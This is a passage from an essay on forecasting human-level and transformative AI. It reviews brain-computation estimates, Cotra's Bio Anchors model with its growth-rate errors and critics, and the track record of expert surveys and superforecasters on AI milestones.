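More than two decades after Bostrom's paper, the plausible range still covered a factor of 10,000, which takes 20 years to cover if computing power doubles every 18 months. Earlier estimates by the multiplication method run from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷. Their rough agreement is weak evidence because they all assume that signals through synapses are the right thing to count, so an error there would affect every estimate. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* instead starts from the brain's capacity to pass messages between its parts. Carlsmith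 reports the result as about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷, near the top of his own range, but he hadn't checked the method.

### Enough hardware, no intelligence

Carlsmith's best guess implies that supercomputers were already powerful enough to match a brain in 2020, yet no human-level AI existed. A forecaster can therefore estimate the brain's computation correctly and still get the date badly wrong by assuming that human-level AI will exist as soon as the hardware is powerful enough.

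The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. By the usual calculation, a cheap computer has far more power than it would need to simulate the worm. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Scientists knew how the neurons were connected but not enough about what each connection did.

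Modern AI avoids this problem by learning from data, but training a system takes much more computation than running it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an image-recognition network used about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and about 10¹⁹ to learn how. A computer fast enough to run a human-level AI might therefore take far too long to train one. Most of the early forecasts left out training computation, and Cotra tried to include it in her 2020 report.

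Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Switzerland, made the best-known promise to build a brain from the bottom up. He led the Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 and aimed to simulate 10,000 cortical neurons in detail within two or three years. In a 2009 talk he said it was possible to build a human brain and that "we can do it in 10 years". That deadline passed in 2019, and no one has yet simulated a human brain.

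Lack of computing power was part of the reason. Markram had estimated that a very detailed simulation would take 10¹⁸ operations a second, and in 2020 even Fugaku had less than half of that. An American supercomputer, Frontier, passed 10¹⁸ in 2022, but that didn't lead to a simulated brain. The missing data were a much larger obstacle. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate for mapping the connections in a mouse's brain. Taking the images would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Having people correct the errors in the map would cost another $7–21 billion. A human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's.

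Kurzweil made a similar mistake. He predicted that computers would be able to simulate the entire human brain by 2025, according to a list of his predictions published by the German computing magazine Computerwoche.

### Are a model's parameters like synapses?

Early forecasters compared the operations per second of computers and brains. After large language models succeeded, people began comparing the models' size with the brain's instead. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and most of them represent the strength of a connection between two artificial neurons. This similarity can tempt people to treat each parameter as a synapse and to expect human-level AI when a model has as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

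Geoffrey Hinton used this comparison in 2023 to explain why he had changed his mind, but he drew a different conclusion from it. Fortune (2023) reports his estimate that the brain has about 100 trillion connections, 100 to 200 times as many as the 500 billion to a trillion in the technology behind ChatGPT. Yet he said GPT-4 had "hundreds of times more" knowledge than any one person, and suggested that it might have a "much better learning algorithm" than the brain.

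Anyone who required a model to have as many connections as the brain would have concluded that AI still had a long way to grow. TIME estimated that models could reach 100 trillion connections in less than five years, or by about 2028. Hinton, however, thought digital intelligence might already be better than the brain and just "not scaled up quite as big". For most of his career he had believed that the brain was better, and had expected machines to improve as he and others made them more like brains.

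Hinton said in a spring 2023 interview, *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence*, that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. The article also mentions how much AI had improved over the previous five years, so the connection count was only part of what persuaded him.

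In April 2025 Hinton estimated 4 to 19 years, or 2029 to 2044. Both dates are a year later than in the earlier estimate of 5 to 20 years, which ran from 2028 to 2043. Compared with that estimate, the new one is not the significant acceleration that PPC Land, a marketing news site, calls it. However, Hinton added that there was a good chance of superintelligence within ten years.

Hinton's comparison suggests that language models store a lot of knowledge in each connection, but that is only one part of learning well. A model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which may explain why it holds more knowledge than a person. People still seem to learn more from each page.

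OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size, so its parameter count is uncertain. A parameter and a synapse may also be different kinds of thing. A synapse changes its strength over several timescales and doesn't always pass a signal on, while a parameter normally stays fixed after training. The comparison also changes if one counts stored information instead of synapses and parameters. Carlsmith cites estimates that a synapse stores between a quarter of a bit and about five bits, while a parameter often takes up 16. The brain would store about 30 times as much as a trillion-parameter model at the high estimate, and nearly the same amount at the low one.

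The number of parameters also does not determine what a model can do. The reasoning models of late 2024 improved because developers trained them differently and let them think for longer. Neither change requires more parameters, so a forecaster who watched only the parameter count would have missed this progress.

### Did the brain mislead forecasters?

The clearest failures were Markram's prediction of a simulated human brain by 2019, Kurzweil's prediction of a simulated brain by 2025, and Bostrom's guess that the software would be ready by 2012. All three depended on learning how the brain works, and neuroscience moved much more slowly than computing. The neuron counts themselves caused little of the error. Bostrom assumed a firing rate at least 100 times too high by Carlsmith's estimate, but his range of dates for the supercomputers was still right.

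Moravec argued in 1998 that AI improves at about the pace that researchers get faster computers, and this general claim behind the forecasts has held up well. McCarthy's view that 1970s computers were already fast enough now looks much less likely, since the systems that transformed the field needed vastly more computation.

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil still expects human-level intelligence by 2029. Legg has said he formed his view around 2001, after an earlier book by Kurzweil convinced him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. At the end of 2011, the mean of his forecast for human-level AI was 2028. The news aggregator Digg reports in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) that on November 25, 2026, he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%. By "Minimal AGI" he means, roughly, an AI that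 can do the cognitive things people typically can, a much lower bar than HLMI.

Neither Kurzweil's date nor Legg's has arrived, so neither prediction has been proved right. But both dates are close to the Metaculus forecast of April 2030, while the researchers in the 2016 ESPAI said 2061. If current expectations hold, Kurzweil's and Legg's predictions will turn out to be more accurate than the surveys.

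This is weaker support for brain anchors than it seems. Kurzweil assumed that human-level AI needs 100 times as much computation as Moravec did, but his date was about twenty years earlier than Moravec's 2050. On its own, Kurzweil's higher figure should have made his date about ten years later. His earlier date came from different assumptions about prices and, above all, about how long the software would take, and a neuron count doesn't help estimate either. Legg's argument hardly needs a neuron count, because it rests on the growth of computing and data.

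## Was the brain comparison at fault in the main forecast of 2020?

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), known as the Bio Anchors report, Ajeya Cotra used six comparisons with the brain or its evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. Most earlier forecasts based on the brain had left out training. Cotra then estimated when a developer would be able to pay for that much computation, with a median of about 2050.

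That date now looks too late. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from early 2026, most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra's assumption about how fast algorithms would improve contributed more to the error than the brain comparisons did, even though some of those comparisons were very speculative.

### From a brain to a training run

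Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a single AI model that would be transformative once many copies of it were running. The answer isn't quite a forecast of when such an AI will exist, because somebody might find a cheaper method first, or have enough computation and still fail to build it.

Cotra started from Carlsmith's work and took 10¹⁵ FLOP a second as her central estimate for the brain. She assumed that an AI built with the designs of 2020 would need about ten times as much, or 10¹⁶. Judging by existing neural networks, a model of that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The computation needed to train it is then

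training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*⁰·⁸

where *F* is the FLOP the model uses per second, *P* is its number of parameters and *K* is a constant estimated from smaller networks. *K* × *P*⁰·⁸ is the number of examples the model has to learn from. (A "second" here is the time the model takes to process as much material as a person does in a second, which is three or four words of text.)

*H* is the horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. Cotra thought this would be a few minutes at most for a model that answers customer service calls, but it could be years for one that has to pick up new skills over months, as people do. The compute needed for training rises in proportion to *H*, so a horizon of a day takes 86,400 times as much compute as a horizon of a second. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of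 uncertainty and treated short, medium and long horizons as three separate anchors.

Cotra added three anchors that use biology in other ways. The lifetime anchor starts with the computation a brain does from birth to age 32, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. She raised this figure about a thousandfold because machines need far more practice than people do. GPT-3 had trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had trained for 10,000 lifetimes.

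The evolution anchor counts the computation in all the nervous systems that led up to ours. Cotra assumed the typical ancestor was about as simple as a tiny worm, with 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time over 10¹⁶ seconds. Multiplying these gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. The genome anchor is a compromise that uses the brain's processing speed but assumes the model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with a horizon of years.

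| Anchor | What training has to match | Median FLOP, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person growing up, times about 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, up to about 17 minutes per example | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain speed, genome-sized parameter count | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, about 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
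| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, about 12 days to 32 years per example | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's own judgment. Epoch AI's summary of the report lists 15% for short horizons and 20% for long ones, but the report has 20% for short and 15% for long. The summary puts the medians for those two anchors at 10³² and 10³⁷.

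Cotra also gave no probability to very low computing requirements and partly discounted those up to 10²⁷ FLOP. Training AlphaStar had taken about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that much computation were enough for transformative AI, she reasoned, some company would already have built it. These adjustments removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

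The weights, added from the top of the table, reach half their total in the medium-horizon row. That halfway point is about 12 orders of magnitude above the roughly 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020.

### When could a developer afford it?

Effective compute grows when chips get cheaper, developers spend more, or algorithms become more efficient. Epoch AI summarizes what Cotra assumed about each. The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the richest country's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

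The model gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of becoming affordable before 2030, 10% by 2031, 47% before 2050, 50% by 2052 and 78% before 2100. Cotra assumed transformative AI would not arrive this century if none of the anchors was high enough. She rounded the median to 2050 because 2052 would have looked more precise than it was. Later accounts use both years, and Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review gives 2053 when it compares the forecast with a later model, but these differences are too small to matter.

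In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post announcing the report, Cotra warned that its numbers were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share its main charts widely. She thought the model probably overstated the chance of arrival by early dates, since regulation or other obstacles could delay it, and understated the chance of arrival by later dates, since researchers would have had decades to find other methods.

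### The revisions of 2022 and 2023

Two years later, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She changed her forecast partly because AI had progressed surprisingly fast and partly because short-horizon training now seemed more likely to be enough, which amounts to moving weight from the anchors that require more compute to one that requires less. She had also lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, so part of the ten-year shift came from a change in the event she was predicting.

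In a later online comment, Cotra gave a capability well short of transformative AI roughly a 25% chance of arriving by 2028 and 50% by 2031 or 2032. Her 2020 model had put the chance of affordable transformative AI at about 5% by 2028 and 9 to 11% by 2031 or 2032. The later probabilities are about five times higher, though a reader who compared them thought the easier target accounted for some of the increase.

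Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model in 2023 by adding a feedback loop in which AI that isn't yet transformative speeds up research on better AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Davidson kept much of Cotra's assumptions about growth, so his model had the same main error.

### The growth rates, checked

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data on the years since 2020 and with projections of what AI companies planned to do next. Most of the comparison also applies to Cotra. Astral Codex Ten reports that both forecasters were close on how fast spending would grow and computation would get cheaper. This is impressive because it means they more or less predicted the boom in data centers.

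Cotra and Davidson did not account for developers training each model for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts this growth at about 1.4-fold a year. Cotra and Davidson made a much larger error on algorithms, assuming they would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year when the actual rate was about 3 times. In total, they had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it was growing 10.7-fold.

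The number of years it takes to close a gap is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth. For twelve powers of ten, that is

12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 21.6 years, or 12 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 11.7 years.

Starting from 2020, the slower rate gives a forecast date of about 2042 and the faster rate about 2032. An anchor ten times too high delays the forecast date by 1.8 years at the slower rate and by just under one year at the faster rate. The table applies both rates to each anchor, assuming constant growth.

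| Anchor | Powers of ten above GPT-3 | Year at 3.6-fold growth | Year at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 8 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 10 | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 11.5 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 15 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 18 | 2052 | 2037 |

The highest anchor is ten trillion times the lowest, but at the faster rate the two would be reached about 13 years apart. At that rate, even repeating all the computation of animal evolution would become affordable more than a decade before Cotra's median date.

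These dates are earlier than the ones her model produced because she expected growth to slow after 2025. If prices halve every 2.5 years, the computation that algorithms need halves every two to three years, and spending doubles every two years, growth is only about 2.4-fold to 2.6-fold a year. At that pace, growing by twelve powers of ten takes 29 to 32 years, which is close to her model's median.

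Correcting one input at a time shows how much each error mattered. With only the algorithms figure corrected, effective compute grows about 8.3-fold a year and closes the gap in 13 years. With only the physical computation figure corrected, it grows 4.7-fold a year and closes the gap in 18. The error in the algorithms figure therefore accounts for most of the difference between 22 years and 12.

When Crox put all of Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the median came out at 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* allows a rough check on this. It concludes that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will probably be possible by 2030, with electricity the likeliest constraint. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year for ten years, each FLOP will achieve as much as about 59,000 did in 2020. Such a run would then be equivalent to about 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020, within a factor of three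 of the medium-horizon anchor. At 1.3-fold a year, it would be equivalent to only 3 × 10³⁰, below even the short-horizon anchor.

The faster growth may not last, however. Epoch AI thinks training runs of more than a year are unlikely, and on current trends the largest will reach that limit around 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, 10.7-fold growth would fall to about 7.6-fold.

### A study of six image classifiers

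Cotra wrote that, of the four main parts of her model, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on programs that recognize objects in photographs. They took six leading models from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it was as accurate as AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 contest. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, a halving about every 16 months.

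A halving every 16 months is a 1.7-fold improvement per year, much slower than the 3-fold in Epoch AI's data. Cotra assumed an even slower rate, with each halving taking two to three years. She suspected that progress on a narrow benchmark that many researchers were directly trying to improve would overstate progress toward transformative AI, which might also need separate advances in language, vision and movement. She added that many readers would want to change her estimate, and that some would prefer a faster rate.

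On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the gap between the 1.3-fold she assumed and the 3-fold in the later data comes from the study, and one third from her own adjustment.

One explanation for the study's low figure is that AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019. Astral Codex Ten cites later research in which measured progress differed tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Researchers may run out of ways to do an easy task more efficiently while still finding many for a hard one, and building the most capable AI is always a hard task.

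Image recognition may not have been the problem. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a 2022 estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who found that image models had been improving by 0.4 powers of ten a year, which means the compute they needed halved every nine months. The 80% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 0.78 powers of ten a year, or a halving every 15 to 5 months, so the original estimate of 16 months is slightly too slow to fall within it.

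*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, analyzed more than 200 language model evaluations from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is roughly a 3-fold improvement each year. This estimate is imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months, but even 22 months is faster than Cotra assumed. Much of the data comes from before 2020, which suggests that she underestimated how fast progress already was, not that it sped up after her report.

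### Do brains and machines use computation alike?

In 2021, Yudkowsky published the best-known attack on Bio Anchors, an essay in which he called biology-inspired timelines "the trick that never works". He argued that a brain and an AI use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other uses.

Cotra knew about the difference and tried to account for it by looking at other technologies. Paul Christiano had briefly compared human inventions with their counterparts in nature. The inventions tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy and to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra used these ratios to judge how much less efficient an AI might be than a brain. Her critics doubted that the gap between nature's designs and ours would be similar in every field. One of them later wanted a theory of why the gap should be similar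 before anyone applied it to minds. Cotra's comparison doesn't provide one, and it seems to be the weakest step in the brain anchors.

Separately, Yudkowsky thought the resulting dates were too late. He expected the many people working on AI to find something better before the 2050s if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would not produce human-level AI until then. He gave few numbers, but Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of the debate, mentions that he had offered the economist Bryan Caplan 50–50 odds on 2030, "albeit not totally seriously".

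Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the report. He agreed that nobody was likely to build transformative AI by brute trial and error on tasks that take months, the method assumed in the long-horizon anchor. He thought the report was useful for setting bounds on the date and was never meant to pinpoint it. If developers in 2060 could afford even absurdly large training runs, he would be at least mildly surprised if none of them had found some way to build transformative AI.

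This is a reasonable defense, but it makes the report less informative. Someone who knows only that the requirement lies within the next 20 powers of ten, and spreads the probability evenly, gives each one 5%, or 2.5% if the bound is 40 powers of ten away. In both cases the forecast date depends on how likely one thinks each requirement below the bound is, and to estimate that Cotra needed the anchors Yudkowsky distrusted. Correcting the growth rate also moves the year in which the evolution anchor becomes affordable from 2052 to 2037, as the table above shows.

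Events so far have partly supported both sides. Astral Codex Ten points out that no new kind of AI had replaced deep learning by early 2026, and that measured progress had been mostly smooth, as Cotra expected. The reasoning models of 2024 improved on the trend in the length of tasks AI can do, but they were not the sort of break Yudkowsky had seemed to predict. He was right that Cotra's dates were too late, but they were too late because the existing approach advanced faster than she had assumed.

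### A model with many settings

The blogger Nostalgebraist instead criticized Bio Anchors as an elaborate wrapper around the single assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper as it had under Moore's law, the long-running trend of packing more transistors onto a chip. If prices fall for long enough, almost any amount of computing becomes affordable. Astral Codex Ten answers that every forecast has background assumptions and that the model was still useful for turning them into a date.

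Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress was the input that went wrong, not Moore's law. Nostalgebraist's more general complaint was that a complicated model can depend on one or two inputs, and that Cotra had spent her time on the others. He gave that forecast, which relied on a single paper, as a secondary example.

Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had two more years of data when he wrote in 2022 that algorithms would probably improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident. Cotra had given each anchor a wide probability distribution but treated the rates of change in prices and algorithms as fixed numbers, so the final curve left out any uncertainty about those rates.

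Some critics thought the model was too flexible to be very informative. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls that when the report came out, he went through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed each input to what he thought was more accurate, and got a median of about 2030. A skeptic asked why, if the same method could give 2030 or 2050, he didn't admit that he had started with an intuition and chosen the inputs afterward. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

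Epoch AI's *Direct Approach* objects that the anchors produce a range of more than 20 powers of ten and that nobody can test the model against the past. The model forecasts only the final event, with no earlier milestones. The AI Futures Project avoids some of this difficulty by using measured task lengths instead of the brain, so researchers can check its forecast against each new AI system.

Defenders of Bio Anchors think it was the best method available, though they don't deny that many of its inputs were guesses. One reader, replying to *Draft report on AI timelines*, called it the best thing ever written about timelines and compared using it to using a climate model instead of extending a temperature chart or polling people with vaguely relevant credentials. The reader also thought people who disagreed with Cotra should put their own inputs into her framework. For example, someone who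 believes data is scarcer than computation can enter a higher requirement and let it fall at the rate they expect data collection to improve.

That reader wanted lower requirements than Cotra's, and there was a good case for them. In her lifetime anchor, Cotra already allowed AI a thousand times as much computation as a person uses while growing up, yet she gave that anchor a probability of only 5%. Another critic calculated that the lifetime anchor would get about 25% if 85% of the probability were spread evenly over the range from the largest training runs of 2020 to the evolution anchor.

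### The anchor, the growth rate or the narrow range?

The expected growth rate caused the largest error in the forecast that anyone can measure so far. Correcting only the figure for algorithms moves the simple estimate about eight and a half years earlier. An anchor would have to be about 50,000 times too high to cause the same delay at the growth rate Cotra expected.

This doesn't show that the anchors were right. Astral Codex Ten counts the corrected model's date of 2030 in its favor, but compares that date with what people now expect, since transformative AI hasn't arrived. At 10.7-fold growth, the effective compute of the largest training runs in late 2026 would be roughly 10³⁰ FLOP, which is above the median of the lifetime anchor but below the medians of all the others. Cotra's central anchor will have been far too high if transformative AI arrives in 2027, and too low if runs equivalent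 to 10³⁶ or 10³⁷ FLOP don't produce it.

The length of tasks AI can now do doesn't settle the matter either. Astral Codex Ten rules out the anchor for horizons of seconds because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are approaching tasks that take a day. But Cotra's horizon describes the examples a model learns from, and a model trained on short examples might still handle long tasks. Language models get most of their early training from predicting the next word, which is about as short as an example can be. In 2020, Cotra reported that several researchers found it plausible that learning to predict what comes next would account for most of the cost of training.

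Errors about the brain also shift the forecast more than the simple calculation suggests. If the brain's computation is ten times higher than Cotra thought, the model must be ten times larger, and a larger model needs more examples. The formula then gives a training requirement about 63 times as high, which adds 3.2 years at the slower growth rate. Carlsmith's plausible range extends a hundredfold on either side of 10¹⁵, which shifts the forecast by about six and a half years in either direction. This uncertainty is serious, but Cotra's wide distributions covered it.

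The anchors didn't cover the uncertainty about growth. If each anchor is treated as a single point, 3.6-fold growth makes only the lifetime anchor affordable by the end of 2031, for a total probability of 5%. With 10.7-fold growth, the short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors also become affordable by then, and the total is 65%. A forecaster in 2020 who gave the faster rate only a one-in-four chance would have put the probability at 20%.

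## How well have past forecasts done?

In the field's first two decades, AI researchers promised human-level AI and failed to deliver it, as people who doubt short timelines often point out. Since 2022, however, forecasters have mostly expected AI to reach particular abilities years later than it did.

### The years of hype

Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of AI and tracked down the original sources of many predictions to find out how far past over-optimism should count against current forecasts. The hype seems to have peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1962 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his earlier date. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating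 artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

Some of the most notorious failed forecasts are weaker examples than they look. Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained many errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

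In Michie's 1972 poll of experts, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. More than half therefore expected it by 2022, and it had not arrived by then.

Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that did narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. The failed forecasts come largely from a small group of people over less than twenty years, so they are a poor guide to the errors of thousands of researchers in 2023.

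### Always twenty years away?

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made the best-known statistical case against AI forecasts in their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*. They analyzed 95 dated predictions and found that more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made. Experts and amateurs predicted a similar range of dates, and both groups' predictions resembled those that had already failed.

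Writers sometimes turn this into a stronger claim. One example is *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, a Breezy Scroll news article about the 2023 ESPAI. It cites 2012 research, probably this paper, as showing that experts were no more accurate than the public. Armstrong and Sotala couldn't have measured which group was more accurate, because human-level AI hadn't arrived. They showed that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, which is a reason to doubt that expertise made the forecasts more accurate.

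The predictions they studied also came from a narrow group. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the predictions in a similar collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or the people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Experts and amateurs from such circles may have given the same dates because they had read the same books.

If people always predict that human-level AI is about twenty years away, their forecasts will be too early while it is further off than that, right for a short time, and too late afterward. This habit can therefore produce a run of good forecasts followed by a run of bad ones, and something like this may have happened in the surveys of AI researchers.

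### Milestones in the researcher surveys

The ESPAI asked about 32 milestones in both 2016 and 2022. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the forecasts with what AI had done by early 2023. The table gives some of his results and adds a later outcome for the mathematics milestone.

| Milestone | 50% date in 2016 | 50% date in 2022 | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
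| Playing poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Writing simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Writing a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Explaining its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Folding laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not by early 2023 |
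| Beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by early 2023 |
| Proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

(80,000 Hours gives the 2022 date for simple Python code as about 2027, but either date is several years too late.)

The 2016 respondents did very well by this count. Of the milestones that had already happened or whose predicted dates had passed, they predicted six too early and six too late. Only the Angry Birds result fell outside the range they were 90% sure of.

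The 2022 respondents did much worse. Nine milestones had happened, all earlier than predicted, and three before the survey went out. Judges credited ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey ended, with five more. Respondents had expected those five to take four to ten years.

That result was partly inevitable because none of the 2022 dates fell before 2024, so anyone grading them in early 2023 could find early milestones but no late ones. But Alexander also reports that respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, no more than about three of the 32 milestones should have come that early.

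Alexander suspects that respondents were choosing a waiting time that sounded reasonable. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, about halfway between no change and the six-year shift expected if respondents had simply repeated the same waiting time. In 2016 they estimated about seven years for history essays, which happened to be right. In 2022 they estimated about three years, when the correct answer was a few months. The order in which they expected AI to achieve the tasks also correlated only weakly (0.1 to 0.2) with the actual order.

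In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues report at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment processing site from scratch, write a song that passes for a popular musician's, and download and fine-tune a language model by itself. No panel of judges has graded these forecasts yet. Coding agents already complete programming jobs that take people many hours, so AI will probably be able to do the two programming tasks by 2028.

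### The largest miss

In the December 2024 ESPAI, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. One of its AI models had generated the proof, and the company used another to formalize and check it. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also a Millennium problem, followed in November, 23 months after the survey in which researchers had expected a wait of about 29 years.

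Other groups came closer but were also surprised. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. The event doesn't refute this forecast, which called it more likely than not. But if the chance is the same each year, 60% over 15 years is only about 6% a year (1 − 0.4^(1/15)), so the panel wasn't expecting it in 2026.

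Benjamin Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, had given it a 7% chance by December 2027. He had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such progress, in July 2025. Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

### Forecasters with a record

Researchers might do badly because they have never practiced forecasting. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made it possible to compare them with people who had. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part between June and October 2022. They forecast long-term dangers and nearer events, and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right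 and wrong* reports known outcomes for 38 of 172 questions, on subjects including AI, renewable energy and nuclear weapons.

The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, but they differed on AI. Longterm Wiki (2026), an online reference site, reports that the superforecasters gave the AI outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (an exam in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

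These percentages cover only outcomes that occurred, so they favor forecasters who give higher probabilities. A forecaster who gave 100% to every conceivable advance would score perfectly. The experts' lead is good evidence of better judgment only if they didn't also give high probabilities to advances that didn't happen.

The tournament ended just before ChatGPT's release, which partly excuses its participants, but LEAP's panelists underestimated progress on one programming test even though they made their forecasts in late 2025. Their median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in the test, LiveCodeBench Pro, by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. A reader pointed out that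 the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The jump in ability was therefore smaller than the scores suggest.

The same thing happened in the spring of 2026 with METR's time horizon, this time measured as the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

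The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. METR found that its 50% horizon doubled every seven months over the long run. At that pace, going from 3.1 hours to eight, about 1.4 doublings, would take less than ten months. Progress would have to slow a great deal for the experts' date to be right.

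Forecasting platforms have a similar weakness on AI questions. Alexander cites an analysis by Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus users beat a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before, but their advantage on AI questions was about 70% of their advantage overall. The AI questions may have been harder, or users may know less about AI.

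### One year ahead

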